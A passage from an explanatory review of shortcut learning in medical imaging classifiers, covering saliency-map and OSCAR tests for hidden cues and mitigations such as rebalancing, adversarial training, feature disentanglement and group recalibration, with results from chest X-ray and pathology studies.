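| Hands | Guided | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Basic | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knees | Guided | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Basic | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | Guided | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag when a network relied on it, but they also marked it when a network did not. For dogs, the basic method made the network that did not rely on the tag look more reliant on it than the one that did. A tag's sharp edges may be enough to make it stand out.

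The blur was even harder to detect. None of the methods reliably showed that a network depended on it, even when the researchers knew what to look for. Hospital signatures are likely to pose the same problem, because differences in sharpness or compression also affect most of the image and leave no single place to mark.

A developer who does not suspect a tag may examine only images without one. The team therefore compared the maps that faulty and sound networks produced for untagged images, reasoning that similar maps would give no warning. They conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag, but for three of the four methods the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which they class as weak. This means the maps did differ, but a developer normally has no sound copy of the network for comparison.

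This may help explain why *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanation methods may be effective for unknown cues. A saliency map can contain information about a shortcut that a viewer would not notice.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings.

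| Information provided | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Saliency maps lowered the median rating of the faulty network by one point, from approval to indifference. Only participants who were given both a warning and concept scores clearly rejected it. Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on something the user names in advance, such as a tag, so a developer must already suspect the tag to test for it.

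The participants were judging dog breeds, and a radiologist might be quicker to notice a problem when a map highlights the corner of an X-ray. But a map that highlights a plausible region, such as the lungs, could still mislead them.

### Turning maps into a test

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* replaces visual inspection with a calculation called OSCAR. It uses three networks:

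- the one under test, such as a network that detects effusion;
- a network trained to predict the suspected characteristic, such as sex;
- a reference network trained to detect effusion on data in which sex and effusion are unrelated.

For each network, OSCAR makes a saliency map of every test image, divides the map into regions and ranks the regions by importance. It then takes each region's median rank across all images to produce one ranking per network. If the effusion network has learned to use the patient's sex, its ranking should resemble the sex network's.

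Some resemblance is innocent, because both networks may concentrate on the middle of the chest. OSCAR therefore removes the part of each ranking that the reference network's ranking can predict, then correlates what remains. For the tested network T, the sex network S and the reference network R, this partial correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{r_{TS} - r_{TR}\,r_{SR}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TR}^2)(1-r_{SR}^2)}},$$

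where each $r$ is the ordinary correlation between two rankings. If $r_{TS}$ is 0.8, $r_{TR}$ is 0.5 and $r_{SR}$ is 0.4, the result is 0.76, so the reference network accounts for little of the resemblance.

For the biased CheXpert networks, the partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 with one network design and 0.76 to 0.80 with another. It was 0.89 for a network that detected Alzheimer's disease on brain scans, where sex was again the planted cue. The correlation fell towards zero as the team added X-rays that broke the link between sex and effusion. It was also stable when they retrained networks to recognise hair colour in photographs of faces.

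By contrast, testing how well sex could be predicted from a network's features was almost no use for detecting bias. The AUC for predicting sex was 0.924 for the biased CheXpert network with the first design and 0.909 for the reference network, although the reference network performed much better in its worst group.

The team also used the maps to reduce the influence of suspicious regions when the networks made predictions. With one design, accuracy in the worst group rose from 21% to 75% for faces and from 26% to 30% for chest X-rays. With the other design, worst-group accuracy for X-rays fell slightly. The team suggests that the method worked less well on X-rays because effusions do not always appear in the same place. The cues to sex also seemed to be spread across the chest, which would make them hard to suppress region by region.

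OSCAR can find a cue that no human can see, but someone still has to name the characteristic and record it for every image. The method also needs roughly aligned X-rays and enough varied data to train the reference network. A high correlation shows that two networks rank the same regions as important, but they may use different features within those regions, so it is weaker evidence of reliance than a test with edited images.

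### How often researchers run such tests

These methods are still far from routine. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and analysed 37 in detail. They sort detection methods by whether they examine the model, examine the data, or are based on uncertainty or bias. They report that most current machine learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor mention them.

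Software may make testing easier. *SHORTKIT-ML* describes a framework that examines the features of medical imaging models in several ways. According to its introduction, a shortcut in a foundation model's features can spread to many later uses. Checking the features once could therefore be efficient, but the classifiers built on them would still need their own tests.

The table compares the tests, including those from earlier sections.

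| Test | Question it answers | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data audit | Could a recorded cue help to predict the label? | Labels, records and images | Unrecorded cues; whether a model uses the cue |
| Cue-only test | How well can a model predict without the medical content? | A reliable way to hide that content | Which cue remains; whether a model uses it when the medical content is visible |
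| Matched test set | How well does the model do when suspected cues no longer help? | Records of the cues and enough similar cases | Unrecorded cues; which of the matched cues mattered |
| Subgroup test | Does performance hold within each level of a cue? | A record of the cue and enough cases in each group | Why the groups differ |
| Varying the encoding (Brown and colleagues) | Do errors change with how strongly a model encodes a characteristic? | The training data and many retrained models | The size of the effect; the behaviour of one finished model |
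| Edited-image test | Does changing this feature change the prediction? | The model and an editor that changes nothing else | Cues that nobody thought to edit |
| Saliency map | Which regions affect the score? | Usually access to the model's internal calculations | Cues spread across the image; which feature of a region matters |
| OSCAR | Does the model rank regions like one that predicts the suspected characteristic? | Aligned images, a recorded characteristic and two extra models | Unnamed cues; whether both models use the same feature |

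## Removing the dependence, and what takes its place

A developer whose model relies on a shortcut can change the training data, the training procedure or the finished model's output. Each approach has worked in some experiments, but most require someone to name the cue and record it for every training image.

### Changing the data

The best solution is to collect diseased and healthy cases in the same way, at the same hospitals and over the same months. The Henry Ford COVID-19 data set was collected this way, and the model trained on it did about as well at other institutions as on its internal test.

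If the images already exist, developers can rebalance them. Suppose a collection has 475 diseased images and 25 healthy ones from hospital A, and 475 healthy images and 25 diseased ones from hospital B. If developers train the network on each image in the two groups of 25 19 times as often as on each of the others, the hospital no longer predicts the disease.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* tested rebalancing on chest X-rays chosen so that 95% followed a pattern linking the patient's sex to pleural effusion. On test images with the pattern reversed, the AUC was 0.46 without rebalancing and 0.84 with it.

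Rebalancing depends on exceptions, the images that break the link between hospital and disease. If there are only 25 of them, a network that sees them repeatedly may memorise them. A data set that takes each label from a different source has no exceptions to repeat.

Cropping or masking works for a cue that stays in one place. Tsue and colleagues' cancer detector could not use the view markers on mammograms because the team had removed everything outside the breast. But masking can't remove a hospital signature that covers the whole image. Developers can train on edited images that break an association, although RoentMod's synthetic X-rays introduced a new association.

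### Penalising features that reveal the hospital

Adversarial training adds a second classifier, which tries to predict the hospital from the network's features. The classifier learns to do this as well as it can, while the layers that produce the features learn to make it fail. Those layers minimise

$$L = L_{\text{disease}} - \lambda L_{\text{hospital}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Brown and colleagues used the same method to make their networks encode age less strongly.

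*Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026) applied it to tissue slides. The detailed figures here come from an earlier version, *Adversarial Hospital-Invariant Feature Learning for WSI Patch Classification* (Zhang and Luber, 2025). The foundation models stayed unchanged, and a small added network transformed their features. The task was to distinguish two types of breast cancer in 4,029 image patches from four TCGA hospitals. The table gives the AUCs for one foundation model, UNI.

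| Method | Recognising the hospital | Recognising the cancer type |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.948 | 0.982 |
| Colour distortion | 0.914 | 0.920 |
| Canonical correlation analysis, which aligns the hospitals' features | 0.450 | 0.470 |
| Adversarial training | 0.579 | 0.961 |

Adversarial training hid most of the hospital signal but made diagnosis slightly worse. A penalty strength $\lambda$ of 0.1 had little effect on hospital recognition, while a $\lambda$ of 5 harmed diagnosis.

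The 0.579 figure may exaggerate how much hospital information disappeared. Zhang and Luber do not describe training a new hospital classifier afterwards, so the score may come from the one the features were trained against. Its accuracy of 0.22 and F1 score of 0.09 are about what it would get by assigning every patch to the same hospital. A new classifier might still find information that this one missed.

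The diagnostic task was also easy. The team kept only patches that another model had already classified correctly with high confidence, and even a network with no pathology training reached an AUC of 0.93. According to the abstract, the method helps at unseen hospitals, but the reported cross-validation separated the data by slide, so slides from the same hospital could appear in both the training and test sets.

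In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) applied the penalty and then trained a new classifier to tell NIH images from CheXpert images. It was 85.0% accurate, compared with 98.9% without the penalty and 50% for guessing. The penalty therefore weakened the hospital signal but left it easy to detect.

Their pneumonia results are harder to interpret. With the penalty, the average AUC on a third collection, from the Radiological Society of North America, fell from 0.780 to 0.724, and the AUC varied much more between training runs. The society had taken its images from the NIH collection and had radiologists relabel them, so this was not a true external test. On CheXpert, the AUC rose from 0.731 to 0.800, but the test set had only eight cases of pneumonia.

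Results from pathology are more encouraging. In *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026) retrained foundation models to reduce the differences between hospitals in the features the models extract. They report consistent improvements across several models and tasks when a classifier trained at one hospital was tested at another. The method can use unlabelled slides from the new hospital but does not require them.

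A much simpler correction is to subtract each hospital's average features from those of its slides. In *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026), a study of stomach tissue, this lowered the accuracy of hospital recognition from 91.0% to 70.9%, where always guessing the most common hospital would score 52%. More thorough methods lowered the accuracy to between 57% and 59%, but their diagnostic scores were 0.814 and 0.825, compared with 0.827 for subtraction. Much of the remaining hospital information was apparently harmless, so developers shouldn't judge a correction only by how well it hides the hospital.

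### Separating the disease from the confounder

Instead of trying to erase the confounder, a network can store it separately. In the 2026 benchmark that tested rebalancing, each network reduced an image to four numbers. Two of them, $z_1$, predicted the disease, and the other two, $z_2$, predicted the confounder. Training minimised

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda D(z_1,z_2),$$

where $D$ measures how strongly the two pairs of numbers depend on each other. The team compared three measures:

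- Distance correlation checks whether images that are far apart in $z_1$ also tend to be far apart in $z_2$. It is zero only if the two are independent.
- Mutual information measures how much $z_1$ reveals about $z_2$. An additional network has to estimate it during training.
- Maximum mean discrepancy measures how much the distributions of $z_1$ and $z_2$ differ. This is a doubtful measure of separation, because two identical copies of a feature have the same distribution.

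The team tested these methods, adversarial training and rebalancing on three data sets. The first contained handwritten digits, with line thickness as the confounder. The second was the set of chest X-rays, with sex as the confounder. The third contained cross-sectional scans of the retina, some showing drusen (deposits beneath it), with an artificial image filter as the confounder. In training, 95% of the images followed the pattern linking the confounder to the label. The table gives the AUCs on test images where the pattern was reversed. Its last two columns are for the X-rays.

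| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans | Accuracy of predicting sex from the disease features | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 |
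| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 5 |

Mutual information and the combination of distance correlation with rebalancing did best. The combination trained much faster, taking three minutes on the digits compared with more than eight hours for mutual information.

On the X-rays, though, rebalancing alone did almost as well as either, with an AUC only 0.01 lower on the reversed test. Its disease features still revealed the patient's sex in 67% of cases (guessing would give 50%). Separation had a clearer advantage on the retinal scans.

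An association of 95% is extreme, although the association in the joined COVID-19 data sets was even stronger. When the team weakened the association, the benefit usually shrank. On the digits, no method helped much until the association exceeded 85%. Each experiment also had only one confounder, which the team had recorded for every image.

### Correcting the output for each group

Kina and Petersen propose correcting the predictions instead. A network trained on data in which most patients with a chest drain have a pneumothorax learns to start from a high probability when it detects a drain, and from a low one when it doesn't. The correction converts both groups' scores to what they would be if the disease were equally common in each:

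$$\frac{r'}{1-r'} = \frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{\pi^*/(1-\pi^*)}{\pi_g/(1-\pi_g)}$$

Here $r$ is the original probability, $r'$ is the corrected one, $\pi_g$ is the prevalence in the patient's group, and $\pi^*$ is the common prevalence that replaces it. The formula divides the original odds of disease by the odds in the patient's group and multiplies the result by the odds at the common prevalence.

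Suppose that 75% of training images with a drain and 25% of those without show a pneumothorax, and that $\pi^*$ is 50%.

| Image | Original probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 75% | 50% |
| Without a drain | 50% | 75% |

The first score was no higher than the prevalence among patients with drains, so the lungs' appearance added no evidence of disease. The second score was twice the prevalence in its group. The correction therefore reverses the patients' order. In practice, the team fitted a correction curve to each group's validation images, giving diseased and healthy images equal total weight.

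This correction brought the DenseNet's AUC to 0.73, whether or not the presence of a drain matched the presence of disease. The AUC had been 0.995 when they matched, but much of that performance depended on the drain.

Recalibration seems to have overcorrected the two foundation models. Before it, both did better when drain and disease agreed. Afterwards, MedSigLIP had an AUC of 0.757 when they agreed and 0.874 when they disagreed, and MedImageInsight had 0.730 and 0.893. The test set of 100 images is too small to be sure of the cause.

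The correction also requires knowing each patient's group when the model is in use. If someone wrongly records the first patient in the table as having no drain, the formula changes 75% to 90% instead of 50%. The program that labelled drains for the study had an AUC of only 0.84 in a test on 60 images. Scanners are easier to identify, because image files often record the machine, but a new hospital's scanner may not match any group in the training data.

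Recalibration doesn't change the order of patients within a group, either. If no patients arriving in an emergency department have a drain, recalibration can make their probabilities better suited to a fixed threshold, but it won't make the model better at ranking them.

Hospitals will seldom find published evidence on whether a model's probabilities are reliable. Phuntsho and colleagues found evidence on calibration or uncertainty in only 10 of the 705 foundation model studies they reviewed.

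### When another cue takes over

A network that can no longer use one cue may switch to another, as Hill and colleagues found when they tried to stop networks from predicting beer drinking from knee X-rays. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* acknowledges that controlling one confounder does not rule out others.

For example, even if pneumonia were equally common in the Mount Sinai and NIH data, a network could still improve its predictions by distinguishing images from Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department.

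Developers therefore need to test a repaired model for other cues as well as the one they removed. If hospital recognition falls but performance at new hospitals doesn't improve, the model may be relying on a substitute cue, or the original cue may never have mattered much.

### When the cue carries medical information

A cue can also carry real information about the patient. For example, the look of a portable X-ray gives some indication of how ill the patient is. Bouaziz and Chebouba warn that when site and disease are correlated, removing site information can remove useful signal.

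This can happen even if the site has no effect on the network's features. Suppose a feature averages 1 in cancer and 0 in healthy tissue at every hospital. If 80% of hospital A's slides and 20% of hospital B's show cancer, the feature's overall averages are 0.8 at A and 0.2 at B. Subtracting each hospital's average leaves a typical cancer slide from A at 0.2 and a typical healthy slide from B at −0.2, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.4.

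The order of slides within each hospital stays the same, so this matters most when both hospitals share one classifier or threshold. Calculating the averages from equal numbers of cancer and healthy slides at each hospital would avoid the problem, but this requires labels from every hospital.

Whether to remove a cue that reflects severity depends, as with hip fractures, on whether the model works alone or advises a doctor who already knows how ill the patient is. If it advises a doctor, supplying the context as a separate input, as Badgeley and colleagues suggest, seems better than trying to erase it from the image.

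### Corrections that work at only one hospital

A study led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and published in Nature Medicine in 2024 tested whether repairs carry over to other hospitals. According to Anne Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, from MIT News, the researchers trained models on chest X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to detect fluid in the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart.

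Most of the models had fairness gaps, meaning their accuracy differed between men and women or between Black and white patients. Models that were better at predicting sex or race tended to have larger gaps. This is consistent with the models using demographics as a shortcut but doesn't prove that they do.

The team tried two fixes. One trained models to improve performance for whichever group had the worst results, and the other used adversarial training to remove demographic information. Both reduced the gaps between groups on new Beth Israel patients with little loss of overall performance.

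The researchers then ran the corrected models on five data sets from other hospitals. Overall accuracy remained high, but some models again had large fairness gaps. Adversarial training carried over slightly better than the other method. The failures probably occurred because both methods had adjusted the models to the patients and images at one hospital. Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, advises hospitals to test any outside model on their own data and, if they have enough, to train on it.

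Later work has improved the fixes but has not solved the problem. Harvard Medical School describes FAIR-Path, which trains pathology models to emphasise differences between cancer types and play down those between demographic groups. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, the paper that introduced PathoROB, reports that more robust foundation models and corrections applied after training reduce, but do not yet eliminate, the risk of errors caused by the hospital signature.
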